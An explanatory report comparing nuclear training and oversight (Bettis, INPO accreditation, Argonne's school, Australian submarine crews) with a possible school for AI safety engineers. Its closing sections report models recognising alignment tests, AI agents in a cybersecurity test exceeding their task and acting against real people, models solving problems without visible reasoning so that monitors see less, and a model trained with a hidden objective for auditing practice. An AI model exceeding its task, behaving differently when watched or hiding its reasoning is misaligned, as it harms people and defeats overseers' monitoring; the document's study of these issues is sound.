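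A month later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1999) acknowledged much progress but complained that work on the last commitments was "languishing." According to the chronology in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 93-3, Improving DOE Technical Capability in Defense Nuclear Facilities*, the department asked to close the matter in October, and the Safety Board agreed on November 9, 1999, ending a process that had taken more than six years.

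The closure means that the Safety Board was satisfied with the department's work on the plan. It is weaker evidence that federal engineers could by then challenge the contractors, because staffing plans and completed qualifications do not measure that ability. In 2004 the Safety Board recommended that the department give a central, technically competent authority control over safety requirements and exceptions to them. This suggests that five years after the closure, the Safety Board still thought the department's experts lacked power.

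### NASA and the submarines

In August 2002, NASA's administrator wrote to the Secretary of the Navy to propose an exchange. Submarines and spacecraft are both complicated machines that keep people alive in places where a failure can kill them. The Navy had also stayed safe while its budgets and production shrank, as NASA would have to do, and NASA was considering nuclear power for spacecraft.

The team spent most of the first stage on the Navy's SUBSAFE program, watching auditors at work in Groton, Connecticut, and visiting the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine (NASA, 2002). It noted that the comparison between submarines and spacecraft might fail in some respects. For example, the two offer different chances to recover from a critical failure, and every pound matters more in a spacecraft. The team's first proposals were mostly that NASA should consider copying the way the Navy verified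 that its safety requirements had been met, and should teach its staff about past failures at both organizations.

The Navy's team visited Kennedy Space Center in January 2003 and saw *Columbia* up close. On February 1 the shuttle broke apart during reentry, killing its crew of seven, and the exchange stopped until mid-April. When it resumed, the NASA team turned to Naval Reactors. NASA lists only five days of meetings with the office, including the *Challenger* seminar and two meetings before the accident. That was enough time to learn how the office made decisions, but not how well its engineers had learned their work at Bettis.

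In the second report, in July 2003, NASA proposed stronger engineering organizations, more independent safety analysis, and new ways for people to raise objections. It also suggested safety training and a version of the Navy's process sponsors for manufacturing. Its main proposals did not include a school like Bettis.

One of the team's proposals was that NASA strengthen its separate safety organizations, even though the team had found that Naval Reactors built safety into its ordinary engineering so thoroughly that it did not need a separate safety office. The reason is probably that Naval Reactors requires every affected specialist to agree before it makes a critical decision. An agency without that practice needs someone outside the project who can object.

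The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, also compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. It found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget had too much control over its technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set those requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA opened an engineering and safety center that year for independent tests and analysis, and later gave its chief engineer the independent authority. It soon delegated much of that authority to senior engineers at its field centers, but both the safety center and the separate line of technical authority outlasted the shuttle. The most lasting result of the comparison was therefore a change in who could refuse exceptions to technical requirements, though it is hard to tell how much of this came from the Navy exchange,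 because the accident would have forced changes anyway.

### Training without the authority and the staff

The three agencies lacked different things. The SL-1's operators recorded that the rods were sticking, but their managers did not act, and the Army Reactors office could not give orders. The Department of Energy owned its sites and could instruct its contractors, but it had too few people who could tell when to do so. NASA had thousands of capable engineers, but project managers could overrule them.

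A course can help directly only with the department's problem, and even there it takes years and needs experienced people to teach it. Training can still be useful without the rest. The SM-1, for example, ran for sixteen years with crews from the course that Graves started. But a plant operator can use good training every day, while an engineer who reviews designs needs time to study them and permission to reject them. An agency that sent its reviewers to a school like Bettis and changed nothing else would mostly get better-informed objections, which its managers and contractors could still ignore.

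## Has common training worked across rival companies or several countries?

Common training standards have worked reasonably well across the US companies that run nuclear power plants. Since the early 1980s an industry body has judged every company's training against the same objectives, while the companies have kept their own instructors and classrooms. The plants have become much more reliable, although better equipment and stricter regulation explain a good part of the improvement. There is less evidence about training across borders. An American school taught foreign reactor engineers from 1955 but had no control over what they did at home. Australian sailors now train in US naval schools, but Australia does not yet have a nuclear submarine.

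### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water that would have kept the core covered. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water before they realized what was wrong. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

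The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended accredited institutions for training operators, and the Navy was an obvious model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already asked its staff to compare the Navy's training with the civilian industry's. *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* (Denton, 1979) relied on Rickover's testimony to Congress for its account of the Navy's program. The Navy chose its own trainees, while the NRC only offered guidance on whom utilities should hire. Over half of the people utilities picked to become operators had little or no nuclear experience.

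Navy and commercial training differed more in who had to qualify and how they were examined than in length. A beginner at a new commercial plant took about 12 weeks of basic courses and six weeks of lectures on the plant's design, followed by four months of observation and simulator practice and then about a year at the plant. The Navy made every enlisted man in the engine room qualify for his own job, while commercial plants needed licenses only for control room operators and their supervisors. Their mechanics and technicians took a training program but did not have to satisfy an outside examiner. Unlike the NRC's inspectors, the Navy's examiners also watched crews carry out emergency drills.

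The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the *Nautilus*. His successor, Zack Pate, was a former submarine officer who had worked for Rickover. A retired admiral, Robert Willard, was still running INPO in March 2026, according to the program of the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). Many of INPO's other staff, and many plant operators, also came from the nuclear navy. They were used to outside teams examining a crew in detail, and INPO evaluates plants in much the same way. But INPO's leaders could not give orders as Rickover could, and had to persuade the companies, because INPO did not own the reactors or pay for them.

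In January 1985 Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill for a National Academy for Nuclear Safety, a single school that would have trained civilian plant staff, according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of the training rules. The bill did not become law. That September INPO opened the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which despite its name is mainly a system for accrediting the utilities' own programs. This suited the industry because American plants came from four reactor manufacturers and differed a good deal even when they shared a manufacturer, so staff had to learn the equipment at their own plant.

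The academy does teach some subjects centrally. Its online system covers those that are much the same everywhere, such as radiation protection and the rules for entering a site. More than 70,000 utility workers used it in 2022 and completed about 733,000 certifications, or roughly ten each, according to Miller (2023) in the NRC's summary of its yearly training meeting with INPO. INPO also ran about 100 leadership courses and seminars that year for about 1,800 people, from first-level supervisors to company directors.

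### How a plant gets its training accredited

Accreditation starts from published objectives and criteria, which mostly cover how a plant decides what to teach and how it checks the results. They leave the lessons to the plant. The underlying method is the "systems approach to training," which the NRC's staff took from the Defense Department. Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs' Accreditation*, a utility's own account, divides the method into analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. To train a mechanic who rebuilds valves, the plant would first list the tasks in the job and decide which ones need formal training. It would then plan the course, write the lessons, teach them, and check whether the rebuilt valves leak. If they do, the course may have to change.

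The plant next evaluates itself against the objectives and reports its own weaknesses. A team then visits to check that report by watching classes, reading records and interviewing trainees and their supervisors. INPO staff lead the team, which also includes people from other utilities. By 2003 each team had a senior industry adviser, usually another company's training manager, according to an NRC meeting summary (2003). These managers therefore help to judge competitors' programs, and their own programs also come up for review.

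The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, rather than the team, makes the final decision, and the plant's managers have to answer its questions. Its members include utility executives, educators, training specialists from other industries and people nominated by the NRC. The board can grant or renew accreditation, put a program on probation for a fixed period, or withdraw accreditation. A plant on probation prepares a plan to correct the weaknesses, and INPO monitors the work. Plants traditionally went through the whole process again every four years.

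Between May 2021 and May 2022, INPO made 22 team visits and held 22 remote board meetings. From July 2023 it replaced the single large visit with smaller ones spread over the accreditation cycle. Plants can prepare for a visit they know is coming, so more frequent contact may give a more accurate picture of them. It may also make the evaluators more familiar with the people they evaluate.

Starting from nothing takes a lot of work. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, and its new owner decided to restart it. Its trainers gave more than 178,000 hours of instruction on over 1,000 topics before the plant regained full accreditation in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*. More than 50 senior trainers worked on the project. Some newer companies would prefer a single school for each design. In 2022 the reactor developer NuScale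 discussed with the NRC a central training facility that NuScale would own and INPO would accredit, according to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Operator Licensing*. That would make sense for a company selling identical reactors to several utilities.

### What the regulator leaves to the industry

Congress told the NRC in 1982 to issue regulations or other guidance on training within a year. When the NRC's staff proposed a rule in 1984, INPO objected. Wilkinson argued that a rule would halt most of the industry's accreditation effort, and others said that utilities would settle for the legal minimum. The commissioners largely gave way, and in March 1985 they issued a policy statement that endorsed INPO's program and promised no new training rules for two years if the industry kept its commitments.

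The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in April 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had called for mandatory training requirements, which a policy statement could not provide. The NRC issued a rule in April 1993, more than ten years after Congress's original instruction. The rule made the systems approach to training compulsory for nine categories of staff, including mechanics, chemistry technicians and engineering support personnel. It followed the industry's existing practice so closely that accredited programs did not have to change.

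Accreditation is now an accepted way to meet the rule, but companies can legally use another. All operating plants had accredited programs when the NRC's *Report on the Effectiveness of Training at Operating Power Reactors* (2023) appeared. NRC staff had watched 19 of the previous 20 accrediting board meetings and one team visit. The NRC still licenses reactor operators, who take its examination regardless of the quality of their employer's training program.

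Probation does not automatically trigger an NRC inspection. The NRC's *Training and Qualification Effectiveness* (2026), the current inspection procedure, explains that INPO's standard is excellence, so a program can fall short and still be legal. NRC staff read INPO's report, discuss it with the company and decide whether the weakness affects safety. If the board withdrew accreditation, the company would have to show how it still complied with the law, and the NRC would normally inspect. As of January 2026, the board had never withdrawn any program's accreditation.

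### Fewer shutdowns, for many reasons

In the early 1980s a typical US reactor had about seven automatic shutdowns, called scrams, a year. By 2010 the typical number was zero. Scrams are a useful measure because they are easy to count and each one puts some strain on the plant and its crew.

Most of the improvement came before 2000, but it continued afterward. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reviewed the NRC's records since 2000. There were about half as many scrams a year, on average, since 2020 as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The number of "accident sequence precursors" a year, meaning events or faults that noticeably raise the chance of core damage, fell by about 60%. Inspection findings of more than very low significance were about 70% less frequent after 2015 than before, partly because the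 NRC changed how it rated security problems. A few reactors closed during these years, but the declines per reactor were essentially the same.

It is hard to say how much of this came from training. King attributes the better performance to many factors, including modifications that reduce risk, fewer parts whose failure alone can cause trouble, better maintenance programs, and additional safety equipment. Training is not among the examples, though better maintenance presumably depends on it. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* credits the emergency equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident and programs that direct effort to the greatest risks. Regulation changed too. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes a period of stricter operating standards, followed in 2000 by an inspection system based more on measured performance. Utilities also had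 a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

Inspectors' findings provide a more direct measure of training. From 2018 to 2022 the NRC recorded 1,912 findings at operating reactors and attributed 35, or 1.8%, to training. All 35 were of very low safety significance. This is encouraging, but the count may miss some poor training because inspectors assign each finding to the cause they think contributed most. If a technician skipped a step because the procedure was confusing and the course had been poor, inspectors might attribute the finding to the procedure.

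INPO probably deserves some credit for the early gains, which came when training changed most. It had accredited 131 programs at 31 sites within about five months of opening the academy. But every utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside the system to compare with.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

The clearest failure under this system happened at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977. Plants of this type dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found that leaking water had left concentrated acid, which had corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would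 have lost cooling water quickly, and the emergency systems would have had to keep the core cool.

The leak had gone on for years and left plenty of signs, including rust-colored deposits on the vessel head and fine rust particles that kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor. The company had put off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of December 2001, but the agency agreed to let it run until February 2002. The plant stayed closed for about two years, and the company later paid more than $33 million in penalties and a settlement with federal prosecutors.

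Davis-Besse's training programs were almost certainly accredited throughout, since the board has never withdrawn accreditation. The accreditors reviewed the training of engineering support staff, among other groups, though it would be unfair to blame them for every corroded part. The NRC's performance ratings had not shown a problem beforehand either.

More instruction about acid would probably not have helped much, because the industry had known for years that boric acid corrodes ordinary steel, and the plant had a program for dealing with it. The people in charge kept the plant running despite deposits that should have worried them. Accreditors can check that a company teaches its engineers to report problems, but it is much harder to see whether managers will stop the reactor when an engineer reports one. Afterwards, INPO asked all plants to study the case with their managers and to investigate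 unexplained changes in plant conditions.

Government inspectors now have less time to look for such problems. In March 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved changes that, with related measures, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. King's proposal included fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. Davis-Besse had failed to find and correct its own problems. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that inspections of how companies do this will come every three years instead of two, with two inspectors instead of four. An NRC employee told CNN's Ella Nilsen (2026) that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, although the employee did not expect the cuts to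 cause another major accident.

### Why the companies go along

The usual explanation for the utilities' cooperation is that an accident at one company would hurt them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other." After Three Mile Island, they could all expect new rules, higher costs and public opposition no matter where the next accident happened.

Suppose a company could save $2 million a year by cutting its training, but the cut would add a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident. The accident would cost the company $5 billion and the rest of the industry $50 billion. The company's added expected loss would be $500,000 a year, so the cut would look profitable, while the other companies' would be $5 million a year. Shared risk thus gives companies a strong reason to police one another, but on its own it does not give each company enough reason to maintain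 its own training.

INPO therefore needs a way to put pressure on a company. It rates plants and shares the ratings with the chief executives of all its members, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO can also complain about managers to a company's directors. After the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, Pate sent the utility's directors a severe criticism of its management, and its top executives soon left. But INPO had been complaining about the plant for years, and the plant closed only when the government ordered it to.

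The offshore oil industry later looked at the same model. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Pate and James Ellis, another retired admiral who was then running INPO, described it to the commission investigating the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. Nuclear power's experience fits two conclusions the commission reached in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report: the oil industry needed effective government oversight to reduce its risks enough, but oversight alone would not be sufficient.

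In the 1980s, most utilities also had regional monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by showing a company in Illinois how it trained its mechanics. Companies that compete directly might be less willing to let each other's managers inspect their work.

The main criticism of INPO is that it keeps its findings confidential. NRC inspection reports normally leave them out, and the NRC tells its inspectors not to reproduce INPO's training documents. The two organizations' senior executives planned a closed session at their August 2026 meeting to discuss INPO's private information, according to the NRC's notice (2026). In 1985, however, Pate promised to name publicly any utility that missed its accreditation deadline.

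Confidentiality probably makes plants more willing to admit their weaknesses, especially since a program can fail INPO's standard without being unsafe. But it also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the board is. The lack of any withdrawals could mean that probation has always been enough, or that the board would never impose the harsher penalty.

### Argonne's international school

Training people from several countries in one classroom began much earlier. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, which led to the Atoms for Peace program. The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology dealt with classified material, so the Atomic Energy Commission needed somewhere else to teach foreign students. In March 1955 it opened the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

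The first class at Argonne had about 40 students, most of them foreign scientists and engineers from around 20 countries in Europe, Asia and Latin America, with a few from American industry. They studied reactor physics, engineering, materials and the handling of radioactive substances, and worked with the laboratory's equipment. The school taught only unclassified material, which excluded weapons, uranium enrichment and naval reactors. Unlike Bettis students, who learned to design a specific kind of reactor to the Navy's requirements, they learned the general principles of a technology that their governments might use in several ways.

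Around 1960 the school became an institute for more advanced work, and it closed in the mid-1960s. By then universities in the United States and abroad could teach much of the same material. The school seems to have succeeded in spreading knowledge, since many of its graduates went home to work in their countries' new nuclear programs.

Argonne's training did much less to spread common safety standards, which was never its main purpose. The graduates went back to different reactors, laws and employers. Argonne had no authority to inspect their work and could not control how they used their education. Munir Ahmad Khan, who trained at Argonne under Atoms for Peace, later led Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission while it worked on nuclear weapons. The United States had tried to limit that risk by leaving out secret subjects, but basic reactor engineering was useful for both civilian and weapons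 work.

### Australians in the US Navy's schools

Australia plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines, starting in the early 2030s, under its AUKUS partnership with the United States and Britain. It has never operated a nuclear power plant on land or at sea, so it is using the American system to train its crews. The first three Australian officers graduated from Nuclear Power School in South Carolina in July 2023. Enlisted sailors followed, and by 2025 well over a hundred Australians were in American training or serving on American submarines.

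The Australians take the operators' course alongside Americans. They study at Nuclear Power School, qualify on a working training reactor, attend submarine school in Connecticut and then join a US submarine. Australian shipyard workers also learn to maintain submarines at Pearl Harbor. The Australians can see material that Argonne's students could not have seen, because an agreement lets the United States share naval reactor information with Australia.

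There is no public sign that any of them attend the Bettis school. Australia will receive its reactors as sealed units with enough fuel for the life of the ship, so it has little need for people who can design a core, but it will need some engineers who can question what its suppliers tell them. Australia has created its own naval nuclear safety regulator, whose staff will have to judge an American design without having taken the course that American reviewers take.

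The training shows that people from another country can meet the US Navy's standard while working inside the US Navy. Meeting it will be harder when they serve under Australian commanders, with Australian maintenance and an Australian regulator.

### Who can say no

The three arrangements differ most in what can happen to an organization whose work is not good enough.

| Arrangement | Who sets the content | Who can refuse a certificate | If an organization falls short |
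|---|---|---|---|
| US power plants | Each utility, following INPO's objectives and the NRC's rule | The accrediting board for programs, the NRC for operators' licenses | Probation and pressure from other utilities; the NRC can inspect or close the plant |
| Argonne's school | The laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission | The school, for individual students | The school had no power over the student's employer |
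| Australian crews | The US Navy, including Naval Reactors | The US Navy, for individual sailors | The United States can delay or refuse to transfer submarines |

INPO's board certifies a utility's whole training program, so a weak utility cannot qualify by sending its few best people to a good school. Certificates from Argonne and the Navy's schools apply only to individuals. American law partly makes up for this in Australia's case. Before any submarine is transferred, the president must certify to Congress that Australia can host and fully operate it. That gives the United States more power over Australia than INPO has over a utility, but only until the transfer. After that, the submarines' safety will depend mainly on Australia's own navy and regulator.

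## What could a school for AI engineers teach today?

A school for AI engineers could already teach and examine statistics, the mechanics of training a model, and most of information security. Interpretability, incident investigation and written safety arguments have working methods, but experts disagree about which ones to trust and how much evidence is enough. The field has few rules as firm as the one about the stuck control rod. The leading companies set different thresholds for the same danger, and it can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

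### Six possible subjects

| Possible subject | Nearest subject at Bettis | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and the design of evaluations | Engineering statistics | Agreed for sampling, disputed for what a test shows about real use |
| How training works | Nuclear physics and reactor theory | Agreed for the mechanics, none for predicting behavior |
| Interpretability | Instrumentation and control | Several methods, all disputed |
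| Information security | None on the public lists | Largely agreed, except on how much protection is enough |
| Incident investigation | None, though the laboratories ran separate courses on tracing accidents | Agreed in older industries, no common practice in AI |
| Written safety arguments | Safety analysis in the design project | Agreed outline, no agreed standard of proof |

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do, or what it tends to do. Suppose a model completes a number of tests without one harmful action. If the tests are a random sample of real use, then with 95% confidence:

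harmful actions per task < about 3 / number of clean tests

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. This arithmetic is undisputed, so a school could teach it and examine students on it.

Clean test results are reassuring only if the tests resemble real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 300 clean results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, and there is no agreed way to correct for this.

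The mechanics of training are textbook material. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. The training program shows it examples, measures its error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight rises. With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − (0.01 × 2) = 0.48. Students could also learn to estimate the number of operations in a training run, which is roughly six per weight for each word or part of a word in the training text.

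A student of reactor theory who knows the fuel, the water and the shape of a core can calculate whether the chain reaction will die away, but someone who knows every weight in a large AI model can only find out whether it will follow its instructions by testing it. AI companies also keep many details of how they train their models secret, so a school would need their engineers as lecturers, much as the Bettis school needed the laboratory's.

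Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. One tool, the probe, is a small program trained to recognize something from the model's internal activity, such as whether a request is harmful. Another, the sparse autoencoder, splits that activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Anthropic continued to use related methods. A school could teach both tools and have students compare them, but it could not yet tell a reviewer to accept a model because its features looked safe.

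Information security is the most mature of the six. Companies have long known how to limit access, keep logs and separate networks, and the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for AI weights in 2024. Which level a given model needs is still an open question. In April 2026, Google raised its recommendation for models with certain dangerous capabilities to "Security Level 2+" to protect against insiders and non-state attackers (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). A course could teach students how to reach that level, though they might still disagree about whether it is high enough.

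A school would at least have cases for teaching incident investigation. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) had gone beyond their task and acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Students could work through the case as naval engineers worked through *Challenger*. But AI developers do not report incidents in a common form. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* was still calling for shared measurements and reporting protocols.

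A written safety argument consists of a claim, such as "this model is safe to release to hospitals," and the evidence and reasoning for it. British nuclear and offshore operators have written such documents for decades. Anthropic wrote one as practice in 2025, on the risk that its deployed models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not fully negligible. It published the document with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

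METR's later work shows that a weak argument can have a sound conclusion. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it found Anthropic's own case inadequate. A survey of staff had too few respondents and answers that were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing reply as a "no." Students could learn to catch that kind of error, but it is harder to teach them how large a survey would have been enough, because nobody has settled that.

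### Existing courses and fellowships

The best-known research fellowship is MATS, which began in 2021 and runs mainly in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2025 round took about 100 people for ten weeks, and the main phase has since been extended to twelve weeks. Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor from an AI company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. Philanthropic grants pay for most of the program, and the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The mentors largely decide what their fellows learn, so two fellows in the same round may have little training in common. This is a sensible way to produce researchers, but headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors need enough common training to follow one another's arguments.

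ARENA, a course in London for research engineers, is closer to Bettis in form. In 2025 it lasted about five weeks, with roughly 30 people in a class. Students first wrote code to build and examine a language model, then studied reinforcement learning (training by reward), designed evaluations, and finished with a project. ARENA's staff set the content and publish it free online, and philanthropic money pays for the course. The course covers the technical half of the table above well. It has much less on security, accidents or written arguments, and five weeks is short compared with the 560 class hours at Bettis.

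Companies also train people directly. Anthropic pays for a fellowship of about four months in which outsiders do safety research under its staff. As at Bettis, future reviewers could learn a great deal this way, but they could also pick up the company's blind spots.

Universities offer more depth but no common syllabus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, led a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. The British government's research funder pays for a doctoral center at the University of York that is to train about 60 students in the safety of AI systems. York also developed a widely used notation for diagramming safety arguments, which makes it one of the few places where AI students can learn from people who have worked on aircraft and railways. A doctorate takes four years, though, so the center could supply a school's teachers more easily than its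 students.

Governments teach mostly by publishing tools and guidance. AISI released the Inspect toolkit for running evaluations. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on good evaluation practice, and in June it released an Engineering Playbook that made parts of its research software public. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, also tests models and publishes guidance. Both organizations presumably train their new staff, but neither has a public syllabus or examination. They have also recruited many people with experience in AI research, as Rickover recruited experienced engineers in his first years.

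### Three companies' definitions of one hazard

The companies' safety frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to reactor design requirements. Each sets capability thresholds at which the company must add protections or reconsider a release. They all cover the hazard of AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more dangerous faster than anyone could test them.

| Company and level | Threshold | Compared with |
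|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |
| Google, acceleration | AI has "substantially" sped up AI progress | Historical rates |
| Google, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | Human researchers |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Researchers in 2024 |
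| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |

Anthropic's threshold dates from July 2026 and is given here in Cotra's paraphrase, from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Google's thresholds come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's come from its 2025 Preparedness Framework, one of the policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so its thresholds may have changed.

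If a laboratory's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some agreed scale, and AI assistance has raised that to 20, the laboratory has met Anthropic's threshold. It is well short of the speed criterion for OpenAI's Critical level, which would be 50 points a year. Under Google's rule the answer depends on what "substantially" means, so an examiner could not mark either yes or no wrong.

Now suppose the pace is only 12 points but the managers expect 20 next year. Anthropic's threshold is met again because it covers expected progress, but Google's acceleration level is not met because it applies only once the speed-up has happened. An engineer who moved between the companies would therefore have to learn a new rule, and a government engineer who oversaw both would need to know which one to apply.

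The companies don't even give the same hazards equal prominence. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's risk report from the month before had left cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

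Each company also judges itself by its own definition. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the Google document, supports the new warning levels but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. A school could teach all three frameworks in a week, but it could not present any of them as the standard until somebody with authority over the laboratories chose one.

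### Measuring the speed-up

Even with a single definition, a speed-up is hard to measure. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR studied the test scores of unreleased models, the computing used in training, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

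The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have resolved the uncertainty.

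In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but did not show how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

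With a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. There is no agreed rule for which number in the range a reviewer should use, and the choice matters because the lowest estimate puts Anthropic well below its threshold and the highest puts it well above. Rickover's habit of designing for the worst credible case would favor the higher figures. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, compared METR's public findings with the threshold and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

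"Speed-up" can also refer to several quantities. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Suppose that progress comes half from bigger training runs and half from better methods, one unit a year from each. To double the total from two units to four while training runs grow as before, better methods must supply three units, so that part of the work goes three times as fast. If research output depends equally on staff effort and computing for experiments, it grows with the square root of each. Tripling it without more computing then takes nine times the effort:

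effort needed = 3² = 9

Cotra's range is four to nine. She raises it to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. One laboratory could therefore be moving two, three or ten times as fast, depending on what is counted. The derivation would make a good exam question, but its assumptions, such as the square root, are still guesses.

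Google reached a very different conclusion about its own work. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section headed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." Because the companies ran different tests, nobody can tell how much less help, if any, Google was getting from its models.

Monitoring raises a different problem because the facts are changing. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another, partly by reading the reasoning the second model writes as it works. That reasoning is less informative if a model can do hard work without writing anything. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. In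 the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The Bettis syllabus has been fairly stable, but a lecture on monitoring written in early 2026 would have needed rewriting by December. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A school could still teach monitoring, but it would have to revise the lectures after each generation of models and put an expiry date on its certificates.

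### A final project with planted faults

Bettis students finish by designing a core that must meet Naval Reactors' safety requirements. AI students could finish by deciding whether a small model is safe to release for a particular use and justifying their decision in writing. The teachers would train the model themselves and plant faults in it, so they would know the right answers.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

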